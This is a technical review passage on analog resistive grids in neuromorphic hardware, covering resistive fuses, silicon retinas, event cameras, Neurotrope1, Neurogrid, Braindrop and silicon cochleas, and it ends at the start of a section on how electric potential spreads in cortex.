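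Harris (1990), in *Analog Hardware For Detecting Discontinuities In Early Vision*, showed that grids of fuses settle where they minimise a quantity known as the electrical co-content. For one component, this is the area under the curve of current against voltage. For an idealised fuse that opens abruptly at a voltage V_off, the total is

E = ½G Σ (Vₙ − Uₙ)² + Σ J(ΔV)

where J(ΔV) is ΔV²/2R up to V_off and stays at V_off²/2R for any larger difference. The derivative of E with respect to a node's voltage is the net current leaving the node, so the currents balance wherever E is at a minimum. A break in the image costs the same amount however high the step is. The grid therefore smooths away many small differences but leaves a large one intact.

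Because J stops rising, E can have several minima, and the grid may settle in one that is not the lowest. In a chain with L = 10 and fuses that open at 50 millivolts, if all the fuses start conducting, the one at a step edge has only 5% of the step across it, so it opens only when the step exceeds 1 volt. If all the fuses start open, the same fuse has the whole step across it and stays open if the step exceeds 50 millivolts. A break gives the lower value of E for steps above about 220 millivolts. Between 50 millivolts and 1 volt, the result therefore depends on the grid's history as well as on the image. The result from an HRES grid does not depend on its history, because its current never falls as the voltage rises and its co-content has a single minimum.

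Harris and colleagues tested a one-dimensional chain in hardware, and it smoothed a noisy step without blurring the edge between its two sides. In *Real-Time Computer Vision and Robotics Using Analog VLSI Circuits*, Koch, Bair and colleagues demonstrated a grid of 20 by 20 pixels that smoothed and segmented noisy depth measurements with many gaps. Harris's 1990 paper relied on numerical simulation for its evidence on optical flow, the pattern of motion across an image.

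The fuse's size limited its use. According to the patent *Resistive fuse circuits for image segmentation and smoothing*, earlier versions needed at least 33 transistors per fuse. The patent's simplest design needs four, but of a type that standard processes do not supply. Its versions made from standard transistors need 7 or 11. Mismatch makes V_off vary from one link to the next, so the same step in brightness can break the grid in one place and blur in another. A large enough speck of noise also survives, because the fuse responds only to the size of a difference.

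One way to avoid both problems is to decide outside the grid which links to break. The chip in *Pixel-level data fusion* had a grid of 28 by 36 nodes, with switches set by a pattern of bits. The pattern could come from a different sensor. For example, jumps in depth detected by a laser radar could mark the boundaries for smoothing an infrared image.

*A Biomimetic Model of the Outer Plexiform Layer by Incorporating Memristive Devices* (Gelencsér, Prodromakis and colleagues, 2011) simulated a hexagonal grid whose links adapt to the image. Each link consists of two memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them. A large voltage difference drives more current through a link, so its resistance rises faster, which isolates the edge. After 30 simulated seconds, the grid's outputs for a clean image and a noisy copy differed by only about 3%. But in a picture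 of a Rubik's cube, the grid treated faint lines one pixel wide as noise and distorted them.

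## Silicon retinas and other vision chips that use a grid

Engineers developed most of these lateral resistors for vision chips. Mead and Mahowald's 1988 silicon retina has a photoreceptor, a grid and an amplifier, and most later designs rearrange these three parts.

### One image through the 1988 chip

Suppose a lens focuses an image of two surfaces on the chip, and the lighter surface reflects 1.6 times as much light as the darker one. In each pixel, a phototransistor converts the light into a current, at about 100 electrons per photon. The current flows through two more transistors in series, and the voltage across them varies with the logarithm of the current. This compresses four to five orders of magnitude of brightness, starting at about moonlight, into a range of voltages that the other circuits can handle. It also turns ratios of brightness into differences in voltage. Brighter lamps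 multiply the light from both surfaces by the same factor, so the ratio remains 1.6 and the voltage step at the edge between them stays the same.

The receptor voltages jump at the edge, but the voltage on the hexagonal grid changes gradually because the receptors on each side also affect nodes on the other side. The amplifier's output is the difference between the receptor and grid voltages. By the chain formula, beside the edge this difference is close to half the step. It falls to 18% of the step one space constant away and to less than 1% at four space constants. Its sign is opposite on the two sides, which produces a light band and a dark band along the edge. Far from the edge, both surfaces produce the same output although one is still 1.6 times as bright, so the chip discards the absolute light level.

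Mead and Mahowald attributed several visual illusions to this kind of subtraction in the retina, and Mahowald later recorded chip outputs that resembled some of them. In simultaneous contrast, for example, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. The chip's output for the patch shifts in the same direction because the background contributes to the local average.

The chip measured a quarter of a square centimetre, leaving each pixel a square about a tenth of a millimetre across. It consumed about 100 microwatts, or about 43 nanowatts per pixel.

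### Comparison with recordings from animals

Mead and Mahowald compared three measurements from the chip with published recordings from animals. Two of the recordings came from bipolar cells of the mudpuppy, a North American salamander. Bipolar cells carry signals from the receptors toward the output cells of the retina, and the amplifier in each pixel represents a bipolar cell.

In the flash experiment, a spot of light appeared over a single pixel and its surroundings. The output jumped at once because the receptor responded immediately, while the grid's capacitance still held the old average. As the grid charged, the output fell to a plateau. Larger spots gave lower plateaus because they lit more of the neighbouring receptors, which raised the average. The mudpuppy cell went through the same sequence far more slowly. Its recording spans about 2 seconds, compared with about 50 milliseconds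 for the chip's.

The background experiment measured how the output depended on the brightness of a small disc at three levels of background light. A brighter background moved the whole response curve toward higher intensities, so the pixel could use its full output range for small differences around the local average, whatever that average was. The mudpuppy's curves shifted similarly, though the procedures differed. The chip's curves show the steady output for a small disc, whereas the mudpuppy's show the peak response to flashes that filled the visual field.

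Mead and Mahowald compared the pixel's response in the edge experiment with that of a cat's ganglion cell, one of the retina's output cells. Both edges had a contrast ratio of about 1.6. The pixel's output and the cell's firing rate both rose on one side of the edge and dipped on the other. Mead and Mahowald described the agreement as qualitative and noted that the cat's retina produces this response in a more complicated way than the mudpuppy's. All three comparisons support the idea that subtracting a delayed local average is enough to produce such responses. They are weaker evidence that the retina uses equivalent parts, because other circuits that subtract a surround from a centre would produce similar curves.

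The grid represented horizontal cells joined by gap junctions. The strength of its links could be adjusted, much as dopamine probably controls how far signals spread among these cells. The silicon substrate, the chip's counterpart of the fluid outside the cells, stays at a fixed voltage, so no signal spreads through it and the design leaves out any field effects between the cells of a real retina. The agreement with the animal recordings is therefore evidence about current passing from cell to cell, not about volume conduction.

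### Feedback and coupled layers

Mead and Mahowald called their first systems "simple and stupid". Transistor mismatch made the picture mottled, which was a serious practical fault. Mead's next retina used receptors with higher gain and fed the grid voltage back to them to keep them within range. Under ultraviolet light, it also stored a correction for each pixel's mismatch. It handled faint patterns well, but needed another ultraviolet treatment whenever the background light changed much.

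In *Silicon retina with adaptive photoreceptors*, Mahowald (1991) replaced that treatment with receptors that adapt while the chip is running. The grid voltage reaches each receptor through a capacitor and cancels much of any change shared by the whole neighbourhood. A receptor can then amplify small local differences without saturating when the scene brightens. Cones in the tiger salamander receive similar feedback from horizontal cells. A much slower loop, which carries only a leakage current, brings each receptor back toward a standard output. Without this loop, the feedback from the grid would amplify the mismatch along with the image.

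Mahowald showed both chips an edge with the same 1.6-to-1 contrast and recorded a row of about 50 pixels. With the first chip, the edge became visible only after Mahowald subtracted the response to a blank field, outside the chip. With the adaptive chip, the edge was clear without this step. The pixels still differed in gain, which the slow loop cannot correct. The adaptation also produced after-images, because it cancels any constant pattern, whether from mismatched transistors or from an image that stays still too long.

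Boahen and Andreou put more of the retina's wiring on a chip. The cones excite the horizontal cells, which inhibit the cones in return. This loop produces the centre-surround response, and the diffusors in both layers set its size. The working chip had 90 by 92 pixels on a die of 6.8 by 6.9 millimetres, so each pixel was at most about 75 micrometres across.

Kameda and Yagi, in Osaka, used two grids with different space constants and took the difference between them. The short-range grid smooths away noise in single pixels, and the long-range grid supplies the local average. For striped inputs of wavelength λ, the combined response is

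1/(1 + (2πL₁/λ)²) − 1/(1 + (2πL₂/λ)²)

where L₁ is the shorter space constant and L₂ the longer. The response is greatest at λ = 2π√(L₁L₂). With L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 10, for instance, stripes 20 nodes apart keep 82% of their height, stripes 200 nodes apart keep 9%, and stripes 4 nodes apart keep about a third. A single grid subtracted from the raw receptor signal would pass the finest stripes, and the noise, almost unchanged.

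### Grids that smooth motion

In all of these chips, the grid averages a measure of light. In 1988 Hutchinson, Koch, Luo and Mead described grids that instead average the optical flow, the velocity of the image at each point, after a circuit has computed it from the light.

A single point in an image does not contain enough information to determine its velocity. Let E be the brightness, with Eₓ and E_y its rates of change across the image in the two directions and E_t its rate of change in time. If each part of the scene keeps its brightness as it moves, then the horizontal velocity u and the vertical velocity v satisfy

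Eₓu + E_y v + E_t = 0

This is one equation with two unknowns. A long tilted line that drifts past a small window looks the same whether it is moving sideways or upward. The usual remedy, which Horn and Schunck had introduced for digital computers, is to assume that neighbouring points have similar velocities. The best estimate then minimises

Σ (Eₓu + E_y v + E_t)² + λ Σ [(uⱼ − u)² + (vⱼ − v)²]

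where the second sum runs over pairs of neighbours and λ, here a constant and not a wavelength, sets how strongly the method favours smoothness. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each u is zero:

λ Σⱼ (uⱼ − u) − Eₓ²u − EₓE_y v − EₓE_t = 0

This is Kirchhoff's current law for a node whose voltage represents u. The lateral links have conductance λ, the leak has conductance Eₓ², and the last term is a current that the circuit injects. A second grid holds v, and the term in EₓE_y couples the two grids at every pixel.

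The main difference from a silicon retina is that the image controls the leak. For the u grid taken alone, the space constant is √λ/|Eₓ|. It is short at a sharp vertical edge, where the image gives good evidence of horizontal motion, and very long in a blank area, where it gives none. When a plain white square moves to the right, only its left and right edges reveal the speed. The leak is zero in the blank interior, so each node there settles at the average of its neighbours, and the speed measured at the edges spreads inward until it fills the square.

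The speed would also spread outward into a blank, stationary background. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore added binary switches that could disconnect the grid at object boundaries. Resistive fuses could also do this. The current flows in the same way whether the node voltages represent brightness or speed, so this kind of grid is a general device for filling in and smoothing maps, with the retina as one application.

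### Why the line stalled

By the early 2000s, few groups were still developing silicon retinas. Delbruck and colleagues, who name the laboratory in Osaka as one of the exceptions, attribute this to problems with the pixels. Each pixel needed many transistors, so a chip could hold only a few thousand pixels. The transistors were also poorly matched, which caused fixed-pattern noise, light and dark dots that stay in place while the scene changes. Meanwhile, ordinary digital cameras were producing clean pictures with a million pixels or more.

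Costas-Santos, Serrano-Gotarredona and colleagues (2007) describe a chip from Seville in *A Spatial Contrast Retina With On-Chip Calibration for Neuromorphic Spike-Based AER Vision*. The chip used a grid of diffusors to compare each pixel's photocurrent with the local average. Some of the currents were only a few picoamperes, and the noise could be severe. They measured a mismatch between pixels of 57% (standard deviation) in indoor light. A calibration circuit in every pixel reduced it to 6.6%, but such circuits take up space, and the chip had only 32 by 32 pixels.

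Like a pixel in a silicon retina, an event camera's pixel starts with the logarithm of the light, but it then amplifies only the change since its last event. When the change passes a threshold, the pixel sends out an event and starts again from the new level, so fixed offsets cancel. The pixel uses its own past level as the reference, whereas a silicon retina uses an average over neighbouring pixels, so it needs no connection to its neighbours.

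According to Delbruck and colleagues, event cameras lacked a surround because its benefits were not evident and nobody knew how to build one that was both compact and precise. Companies had also begun to compete over the number and size of pixels. The table shows the pixel sizes that a grid would have had to fit into. Most of the later entries come from a comparison in *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues, 2026). The sizes for the two oldest chips are upper limits, calculated by dividing each chip's area by its number of pixels.

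| Sensor | Year | Grid | Pixels | Pixel size (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mead and Mahowald | 1988 | Yes | 48 × 48 | 104 |
| Boahen and Andreou | 1991 | Yes | 90 × 92 | 75 |
| Costas-Santos and colleagues | 2007 | Yes | 32 × 32 | 58 × 56 |
| Lichtsteiner's event camera | 2006 | No | 128 × 128 | 40 × 40 |
| Brandli's event camera | 2014 | No | 240 × 180 | 18.5 × 18.5 |
| Suh's event camera | 2020 | No | 1280 × 960 | 4.95 × 4.95 |

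### Event cameras with a surround

Independent pixels can send redundant events. If the light on a blank wall flickers, every pixel pointed at the wall sends events that all carry the same information.

The camera that Delbruck and colleagues proposed in 2022 restores the grid to suppress this repetition. Each pixel still sends an event when a signal changes by more than a threshold, but the signal is now the difference between the receptor's voltage and the grid's. A change shared by the whole neighbourhood moves both voltages together, so it produces no event. Most older silicon retinas output this difference continuously instead of sending events when it changes.

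The group tested the design by feeding ordinary video into a computer model of the camera. They set the threshold at 0.2 natural-logarithm units, a 22% rise in brightness, and the space constant at 10 or 30 pixels. For a spot that flashed brighter and darker than its grey background, the number of events fell by about 60%, from 302,000 to 124,000. Pixels inside the spot stopped sending events, while those near its edge sent more than before, because the grid moved against the receptor there. A flashing uniform spot is close to the ideal case for a surround. For a rapid pan across a finely detailed outdoor scene, the rate fell only from 4.8 to 3.6 million events per second, although the soft clouds disappeared almost entirely.

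The Swiss research centre CSEM later designed a centre-surround sensor for industry. *An Event-Based Line Sensor with Configurable Antagonistic Center Surround* (Di Girolamo, Metzner and Urhan, 2025) describes two rows of 512 pixels, a format suited to inspecting objects that move past on a production line. The pixels are 9.6 micrometres apart, about half the spacing in Brandli's camera, and the user can adjust the surround to filter out troublesome lighting. The paper reports a delay of 12 microseconds per event, a brightness range above 120 decibels (a factor of a million) and a power consumption below 250 milliwatts. These figures come from simulation, so they do not yet show how well such a small surround would match from pixel to pixel in silicon.

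Engineers have fabricated event sensors that compare neighbouring pixels, but the published descriptions of two recent ones do not involve a resistive grid. *Event-Driven Vision Sensor With In-Pixel Spatial Contrast Computation Capabilities and On-Chip AER* (de la Rosa Vidal, Leñero Bardallo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip of 128 by 128 pixels that finds spatial contrast from the timing of each pixel's signal relative to its four neighbours. *A 132 by 104 10μm-Pixel 250μW 1kefps Dynamic Vision Sensor with Pixel-Parallel* (Li, Longinotti and colleagues) describes a chip whose readout system processes all the pixels in parallel and suppresses redundant events before any data leave the chip. Both chips remove some of the repetition that a surround would remove, but neither depends on voltage spreading from pixel to pixel. This suggests that an engineer who wants only the filtering can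 get it without a grid.

*Tau-cell-based Analog Silicon Retina with Spatio-Temporal Filtering and Contrast Gain Control* (Phillip, Jainwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a retina that uses a grid of transistors. The retina smooths the image once for the centre of each pixel's response and again, more widely and with a delay, for the surround. It also uses a grid to lower a pixel's gain when nearby contrast is strong. The group tested the full retina in circuit simulation but fabricated only one pixel, which consumed 369 nanowatts and matched the software model of its behaviour over time fairly well. Because the fabricated pixel had no neighbours, this measurement could not test the grid.

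### The silicon retina on SCAMP-5

A simplified version of the retina that Phillip and colleagues simulated has since run on a complete chip, SCAMP-5, a programmable vision chip from the University of Manchester with a small analog processor in every pixel. Carey, Lopich and colleagues (2013) reported the fabricated chip in *A 100,000 fps vision sensor with embedded 535GOPS/W 256×256 SIMD processor array*. It has 256 by 256 pixels, each 32 by 32 micrometres. All the processors carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, and each can exchange values with its four neighbours.

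A programmer could blur an image on such a chip by having every processor repeatedly average its value with its neighbours' values, but this would calculate the spread rather than physically produce it. SCAMP-5 has separate hardware for blurring. *Mapping Image Transformations Onto Pixel Processor Arrays* (2024) labels the blur circuit an accelerator, distinct from the arithmetic unit, in its diagram of the processor. Carey and colleagues list a diffusion network among the parts of each pixel, and Lewandowski and colleagues state that the smoothing takes place in a resistive network.

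In a smaller prototype that preceded the chip, transistors acting as resistors linked the analog wiring of adjacent processors into a network, and a control voltage set how far a signal spread. A single instruction let the stored image flow into the network as currents and saved the smoothed result. Switches could also break the network at chosen places. A grid of this kind couples its nodes only while the blur instruction is running, unlike the grid in Mead and Mahowald's chip, which couples them all the time. Lewandowski and colleagues use the result as a Gaussian blur, although a plain grid gives the more sharply peaked curve described earlier.

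Their retina uses the grid three times in each cycle, for the centre, the surround and the gain control. In the final stage, model neurons add up the signal, leak, and fire when they reach a threshold. The program must store at least seven values per pixel from one cycle to the next, but each processor has only six analog registers. The group therefore joined the processors into blocks of four, which reduced the resolution to 128 by 128. Before each blur, the program copies the value to all four processors in a block so that the grid receives a complete image.

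The chip ran about 10,000 cycles per second when it did not send out its results. Sending them lowered the rate to 580 frames per second for one type of event, and to 280 for separate brightening and darkening events. In ordinary room light it worked reasonably well at 100 to 200 frames per second, using less than a watt. Repeated analog arithmetic added so much noise that the group had to simplify several steps, but the grid, the oldest part of the design, added almost none.

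To test whether the extra processing is useful, Lewandowski and colleagues trained small neural networks on events from the retina and on events from a standard event camera. They generated both sets on a graphics processor, without noise, because recording enough labelled video with the chip would have been impractical. In one task, predicting where people look in a video, the retina's events gave a 13% lower error score (0.695 against 0.799) and were 47% sparser. In the other, reconstructing the original picture, the retina's score was about 30% worse, as expected for a system that discards absolute brightness.

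These results are stronger evidence for the retina model as a whole than for its grid. When the group varied the width of the blur in the gain-control stage, the error score stayed between 0.70 and 0.72, so they concluded that even purely local processing might be enough there. They did not run the same test on the surround, so the share of the improvement that comes from lateral spread is unknown.

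## Grids and continuous materials that stand for a shared medium

In most silicon retinas, the grid represents cells joined by gap junctions. A few designers have instead used a grid, or a single piece of conducting material, to represent something outside the elements that they all share, such as a fluid or a chemical dissolved in it. These designs more closely resemble the fluid between cortical neurons. The degree of resemblance depends on what spreads, how far it spreads, and whether the elements both change the medium and respond to it.

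### Neurotrope1 and its artificial extracellular space

The chip closest in design intent is Neurotrope1, described in *Topographic Map Formation by Silicon Growth Cones* (Taba and Boahen, 2002), which was built to wire itself the way a developing brain does. In an embryo, growing nerve fibres have tips called growth cones, which find their way by sensing the chemicals around them. In Taba and Boahen's model, a neuron that fires releases a chemical called neurotropin, and growth cones whose cells are firing move toward the highest concentration. Fibres from cells that fire at the same time therefore end up in the same place.

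The chip has an array of 40 by 20 growth-cone circuits interleaved with 20 by 20 neurons, on 11.5 square millimetres of silicon. A single transistor channel in the shape of a honeycomb runs between them and represents the extracellular medium. In an ordinary diffusor grid, separate transistors meet at wired nodes. Here the channel is one unbroken piece, and the mobile charge inside it stands for neurotropin. The chip works as follows:

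1. A source cell outside the chip fires. A lookup table gives the position of its growth cone on the chip, and the spike goes there. The growth cone excites nearby neurons through a separate network of diffusors.
2. A neuron that reaches its threshold fires and injects charge into the six channel nodes around it. Spikes in a burst inject more charge than isolated ones.
3. The charge diffuses through the channel until a leak or an active growth cone removes it.
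4. A growth cone that has received a spike drains charge from its own node and from the three adjacent nodes onto four separate capacitors. The first capacitor to reach a threshold resets the others and so indicates which way the concentration rises.
5. If the growth cone's own node wins, nothing changes. If a neighbouring node wins, a microcontroller swaps two entries in the lookup table, and each of the two growth cones takes the other's place.

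Only the addresses in the table change, not the circuits' positions, so later spikes from the same source cell arrive at a different point on the chip. Because growth cones can only trade places, they cannot all gather at the most attractive spot.

Taba and Boahen tested whether the chip could restore order to a scrambled map. They used 480 source cells and 480 growth-cone sites. They abandoned the other 320 sites because noise in the power supply apparently made the neurons on that side too excitable. They started from a perfect map, in which neighbouring source cells lead to neighbouring sites, and scrambled it with 57,600 random swaps between neighbours. They then activated randomly placed patches of 19 adjacent source cells, about 100 patches a minute, to imitate the waves of activity that sweep across a developing retina. After about 12,000 patches, or two hours, the map had become more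 orderly.

The order was limited. Taba and Boahen measured the error as the average distance on the chip between the growth cones of neighbouring source cells, which is 1 in a perfect map. When they started the chip with a perfect map, it drifted to an error of about 10 and stayed there. That is large for an array of 480 sites. If the sites formed a 24 by 20 block, two random sites would be about 11 steps apart in a straight line, or about 15 along the rows and columns. One cause of the error was the size of the patches. When every growth cone but one stayed fixed, the free one still wandered with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 sites in each direction, because the signal attracted it to the area of the patch rather than to an exact point within it.

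Taba and Boahen later connected Neurotrope1 to a silicon retina and showed the retina spots of light (*Silicon Growth Cones Map Silicon Retina*). They give the chip's arrays as 48 by 20 growth cones and 24 by 20 neurons, larger than in the first paper. The growth cones started from a completely scrambled map and became visibly more ordered in about seven hours. When light and dark spots appeared separately, fibres from light-responsive and dark-responsive cells collected on opposite sides of the chip. They attributed the remaining disorder mainly to mismatch between circuits. The poor power supply also drew growth cones toward the more excitable side.

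Neurotrope1's elements both drive and sense the medium. Neurons add charge to the channel, while growth cones remove charge and respond to the differences they detect. Each growth cone senses only the nodes next to its own. How far the charge spreads depends on the leak and on how many growth cones are draining charge.

However, the medium represents a diffusing chemical, not an electric field. Taba and Boahen suggest the chemical could be nitric oxide or brain-derived neurotrophic factor, a growth protein. A chemical remains after its release until something removes it, whereas an extracellular field changes with the currents that produce it. Charge in the channel affects only where future spikes will arrive and never directly changes a neuron's voltage. An ephaptic effect would act on the voltage across a neuron's membrane as soon as the field changed.

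### One grid for many overlapping dendrites

Boahen's group also used grids to distribute the signals that neurons receive. A neuron collects most of its input on dendrites, branching fibres that spread around the cell body, and the dendrites of neighbouring neurons overlap. The group's Neurogrid system has 16 chips with 65,536 silicon neurons each, about a million in all. A single flat resistive grid on each chip models many overlapping dendritic trees (Benjamin, 2021, *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention*). The grid reproduces the exponential loss of signal between a synapse on a branch and the trunk of the tree.

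One grid can replace thousands of trees because it is linear. If every tree has the same shape, each neuron sums the synaptic signals around it with the same weights, and the grid produces all of these sums at once. In a typical setting, the signal from one synapse circuit reaches about 100 neurons, within a radius of 5.6 neurons. Connecting every synapse circuit to its neurons separately would require 6.5 million links on each chip, while a hexagonal grid needs three links per neuron, or about 200,000.

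Sharing also reduces the number of spikes that the digital network must deliver. In Benjamin's example, the network sends a spike to ten places in the simulated cortex and copies it to six layers of neurons at each place, which makes 60 deliveries. In five of the six layers at each place, the grid then spreads the effect to 100 neurons. This produces 5,000 synaptic connections, which would require 5,000 deliveries without a grid.

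In *A Superposable Silicon Synapse with Programmable Reversal Potential*, Benjamin, Arthur and colleagues describe the circuit that feeds the grid on a chip of 65,536 neurons. Because the circuit is linear too, one copy can represent all the synapses of a given type on a neuron. Its current spreads through the diffusors and shrinks from each neuron to the next by a programmable factor, which they set to 0.8 in one experiment. In a chain of neurons, that factor would give a space constant of about 4.5 neurons.

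In that experiment, the neurons inhibited their neighbours through the grid and began firing in a common rhythm. The group varied the synapses' reversal potential, the voltage toward which a synapse pulls the neuron it acts on. As this voltage rose toward the neurons' firing threshold, the rhythm sped up from 15 to 70 cycles per second and the neurons fired more closely together. The full Neurogrid system produced a slower rhythm of 3.7 cycles per second in a network of a million inhibitory neurons. An average neuron in that network fired only about once every nine cycles.

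These rhythms did not come from the grid alone. A neuron on either system continuously receives current from the grid, but its own voltage does not directly affect the grid. It can affect its neighbours only by firing a spike, which the digital network carries to a synapse circuit that injects new current into the grid.

Braindrop, a later chip with 4,096 neurons on 0.65 square millimetres, uses a grid to make its neurons respond to different mixtures of the input signals. Its users write equations, and software assigns each equation to a group of neurons. Neckar, Fok and colleagues (2018) explain in *Braindrop* that this method works best when the neurons in a group respond to many different mixtures. For two signals, x and y, one neuron might respond most strongly when x is high, another when y is high, and a third when both are. The usual way to arrange this is to store a separate set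 of weights for every neuron and send every input to all of them.

On Braindrop, the inputs go only to a few tap points in the array, and the diffusors mix them. A neuron halfway between a tap point for x and one for y receives equal amounts of both, so it responds most strongly to inputs in which x and y are equal. A neuron nearer to the x tap responds most strongly to inputs with more x. In a block of 16 by 16 neurons, Neckar and colleagues needed only four tap points for two input signals and nine for three, instead of 256 separate connections. With two signals, 90% of all possible input directions were within 4 degrees of some neuron's preferred direction, and with three signals, they were within 11 degrees.

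Braindrop also saves circuits because it needs only one synaptic filter for every four neurons. This filter is a relatively large circuit that smooths incoming spikes over time. With more than three input signals, however, the preferences no longer fit neatly onto a flat grid, and the number of tap points must roughly double with each added signal. Neurons far from a tap point also receive too little current to be of much use. Electronic switches cut the grid at the border of each group so that one computation does not leak into the next.

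The grids in Neurogrid and Braindrop represent many separate dendrites, not the fluid between cells. Where dendrites overlap in the cortex, each has its own membrane, so a signal inside one does not simply flow into another. On these chips, all the dendrites share one conductor because this saves space and digital traffic.

### The fluid in a silicon cochlea

In some silicon models of the cochlea, the coiled, fluid-filled tube of the inner ear, a grid stands for a real fluid. A flexible strip called the basilar membrane divides the tube along most of its length. Sound sets the fluid moving, and a wave travels along the membrane. High notes move the membrane most near the entrance and low notes farther in, so the place that moves most indicates the pitch.

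Watts, Lyon and Mead (1991), in *A Bidirectional Analog VLSI Cochlear Model*, started from the equation for this wave in one dimension. For a pure tone of angular frequency ω (2π times the number of cycles per second), the pressure P at distance x along the cochlea satisfies

d²P/dx² = −2ρω²P / [h(S + iβω − Mω²)]

where ρ is the density of the fluid and h the height of the duct. S, β and M are the membrane's stiffness, damping and mass at that point, and i is the imaginary unit, which keeps track of the timing of the wave. If damping is small, the wavelength is

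λ = 2π √[h(S − Mω²)/(2ρω²)]

The stiffness S falls along the cochlea, so the wave slows and its wavelength shrinks as it approaches the place where S = Mω². The wave cannot travel much beyond that place. A higher-frequency wave reaches this limit sooner, where the membrane is still stiff.

Engineers had long represented this equation by a chain of components in which inductors (coils) stood for the fluid's mass. Inductors are unsuitable for a chip, so Watts and colleagues instead let voltage represent the fluid's velocity potential, a quantity whose slope gives the fluid's velocity. Current in a resistor is likewise proportional to the slope of the voltage, so a resistor can stand for the fluid's mass. Amplifiers and capacitors attached to each node stood for a section of the membrane, and the current between them and the node represented the membrane's velocity.

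The test chip built by Watts and colleagues had 545 sections. Waves slowed and shortened as they moved along it, and the membrane's response peaked earlier for a 6-hertz tone than for a 2-hertz one. With other settings, the chip carried waves at frequencies up to 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing. Waves could travel in both directions, unlike those in an earlier silicon cochlea whose filters passed signals only one way. They also expected the chip to tolerate some broken membrane circuits, since the wave could still pass through the resistors that stood for the fluid.

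Watts (1993), in *Cochlear Mechanics*, later reported a working silicon cochlea that ran in real time on 8 milliwatts. Van Schaik and Fragniere (2001), in *Pseudo-voltage domain implementation of a 2-dimensional silicon cochlea*, designed one that models the fluid with a grid of transistors and tested it in simulation. Their grid, like a diffusor grid, is linear in the pseudo-voltage.

A flat grid can represent the depth of the fluid as well as its length. As Wen and Boahen (2009), in *A Silicon Cochlea With Active Coupling*, explain, the fluid hardly compresses, so as much must flow out of any small region as flows in. Its velocity potential φ therefore satisfies Laplace's equation,

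∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0

where y is the distance from the membrane. At a node of a square grid without a leak or an input, Kirchhoff's law gives the discrete version of this equation, in which each voltage is the average of its four neighbours. Such a grid has no space constant. The reach of a disturbance depends instead on its shape. In deep fluid, a wave with wavelength λ along the membrane weakens with distance from it as e^(−2πy/λ), so long waves stir the fluid much farther from the membrane than short ones do.

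Wen and Boahen's chip has two grids of 360 by 13 nodes, one for the fluid on each side of the cochlea's membrane. The 13 rows give the grids roughly the proportions of the biological ducts. A single element joins the grids at the far end, where a small opening connects the two fluids in a real cochlea. The chip also has 360 circuits between the grids, each representing a segment of the membrane. The voltage difference between the grids drives each circuit, and the circuit's output current flows back into the grids. This coupling is continuous, without spikes or a lookup table, and it lets a wave build up that neither a grid of plain resistors nor a single membrane circuit could support.

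Sharing a medium in this way can weaken the response. In an earlier chip with the same kind of coupling, signals from different segments partly cancelled each other in the grid, which reduced the response by 25 decibels, to about one eighteenth of its amplitude. Wen and Boahen added direct connections between neighbouring segments to represent the outer hair cells, which amplify the movement of the membrane in a living ear. In one segment, the connections raised the peak response by 18 decibels, or about eight times, and made its tuning more than twice as sharp. The gain was well below what their simulations had predicted, because transistor mismatch created abrupt differences between segments that reflected the wave. They left the last third of the chip out of their analysis because it did not respond reliably.

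The cochlear grid meets the two-way condition better than Neurotrope1 does, because its elements act on the medium and react to it at every moment. However, its voltages represent the motion of a fluid, not an electric potential in it. Laplace's equation, used here for the fluid, also describes the steady electric potential in a uniform conductor wherever no current enters or leaves.

### Sheets and electrolytes

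Some devices use a continuous sheet or a liquid instead of a grid. Jonathan Mills of Indiana University built what he called extended analog computers around sheets of conducting material. Currents enter the sheet at some contacts, and circuits read the voltage at others. Between the contacts, the voltage settles into a solution of Laplace's equation. Current spreads across the whole sheet, and because there is no leak, the edges and the placement of the contacts determine the pattern. The sheet only conducts, so any response to its voltages must come from the circuits around it.

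In 2017 Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras used a material closer to that of the brain. They immersed an array of organic transistors in a single electrolyte, a liquid that conducts electricity through the movement of ions. Ions from the liquid enter each transistor's channel, which is made of a conducting polymer, and change how well it conducts, so a voltage applied to the electrolyte can control the entire array at once. The group compared this with the way hormones and other substances in the brain's fluid regulate large numbers of neurons together. The electrolyte also connected individual devices without wires, and the group used these connections to detect inputs that arrived at the same time.

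Ions carry the current in the electrolyte, as they do in the brain's extracellular fluid. This makes the electrolyte physically more like the brain's medium than any silicon grid is, although a polymer transistor is far simpler than a neuron and does not generate spikes of its own. The corresponding process in a semiconductor is the diffusion of charge carriers, which is how charge spreads in Neurotrope1's channel.

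### Hales's neuromimetic chip

In all of these designs except the electrolyte, voltage or charge represents something else, such as a chemical, a set of branches or a moving liquid. Colin Hales, who suggests that the brain's electromagnetic fields may be consciousness itself, has proposed a chip in which the field would be physically present and would not represent anything else. *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls this approach "physics replication". The chip would contain an inorganic version of the physical processes by which brain cells signal and adapt, rather than run a digital or analog model of brain tissue.

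According to the proposal, such a chip would produce electric and magnetic fields like those of excitable cells, and these fields would play a part in how it works. They would be quasistatic, changing slowly enough to follow the currents at each moment instead of travelling away as radio waves. A large enough version should give off signals like those that doctors record from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG), or with its magnetic counterpart, magnetoencephalography (MEG). Building such a chip is a stricter aim than matching an equation, because the chip would fail in its purpose if its fields did not affect its own signals.

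The paper describes the conceptual basis of the chip, drawing on an earlier computational study of the electrical behaviour of cells. According to the paper, the first results from prototypes are expected "over the coming years". Notes for an episode of the podcast Diamond Mind also describe Hales as developing the chips. The design therefore shows what a field-based machine might aim for, but is not yet evidence that one would work. Only measurements on a working device could establish how far the chip's fields would spread and whether they would be strong enough to influence its circuits.

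## How electric potential spreads between neurons in cortex

For the cortex, as for Hales's chip, the two questions are how far the electric fields reach and whether they affect the elements around them. How far the fields reach depends mostly on how well the tissue conducts. To find out whether they influence neurons, researchers have had to separate the fields' effects from those of synapses, which they have done mainly in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish.

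### The potential around a source of current

Suppose a tiny source releases a steady current I into a large, uniform conductor. Current cannot pile up anywhere, so all of it must cross every sphere drawn around the source. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², and the current crossing each unit of area is therefore I/(4πr²). Ohm's law says that this current density equals the conductivity σ times the electric field E, so

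E = I/(4πσr²)

Adding up the field from far away to the distance r gives the potential:

V = I/(4πσr)

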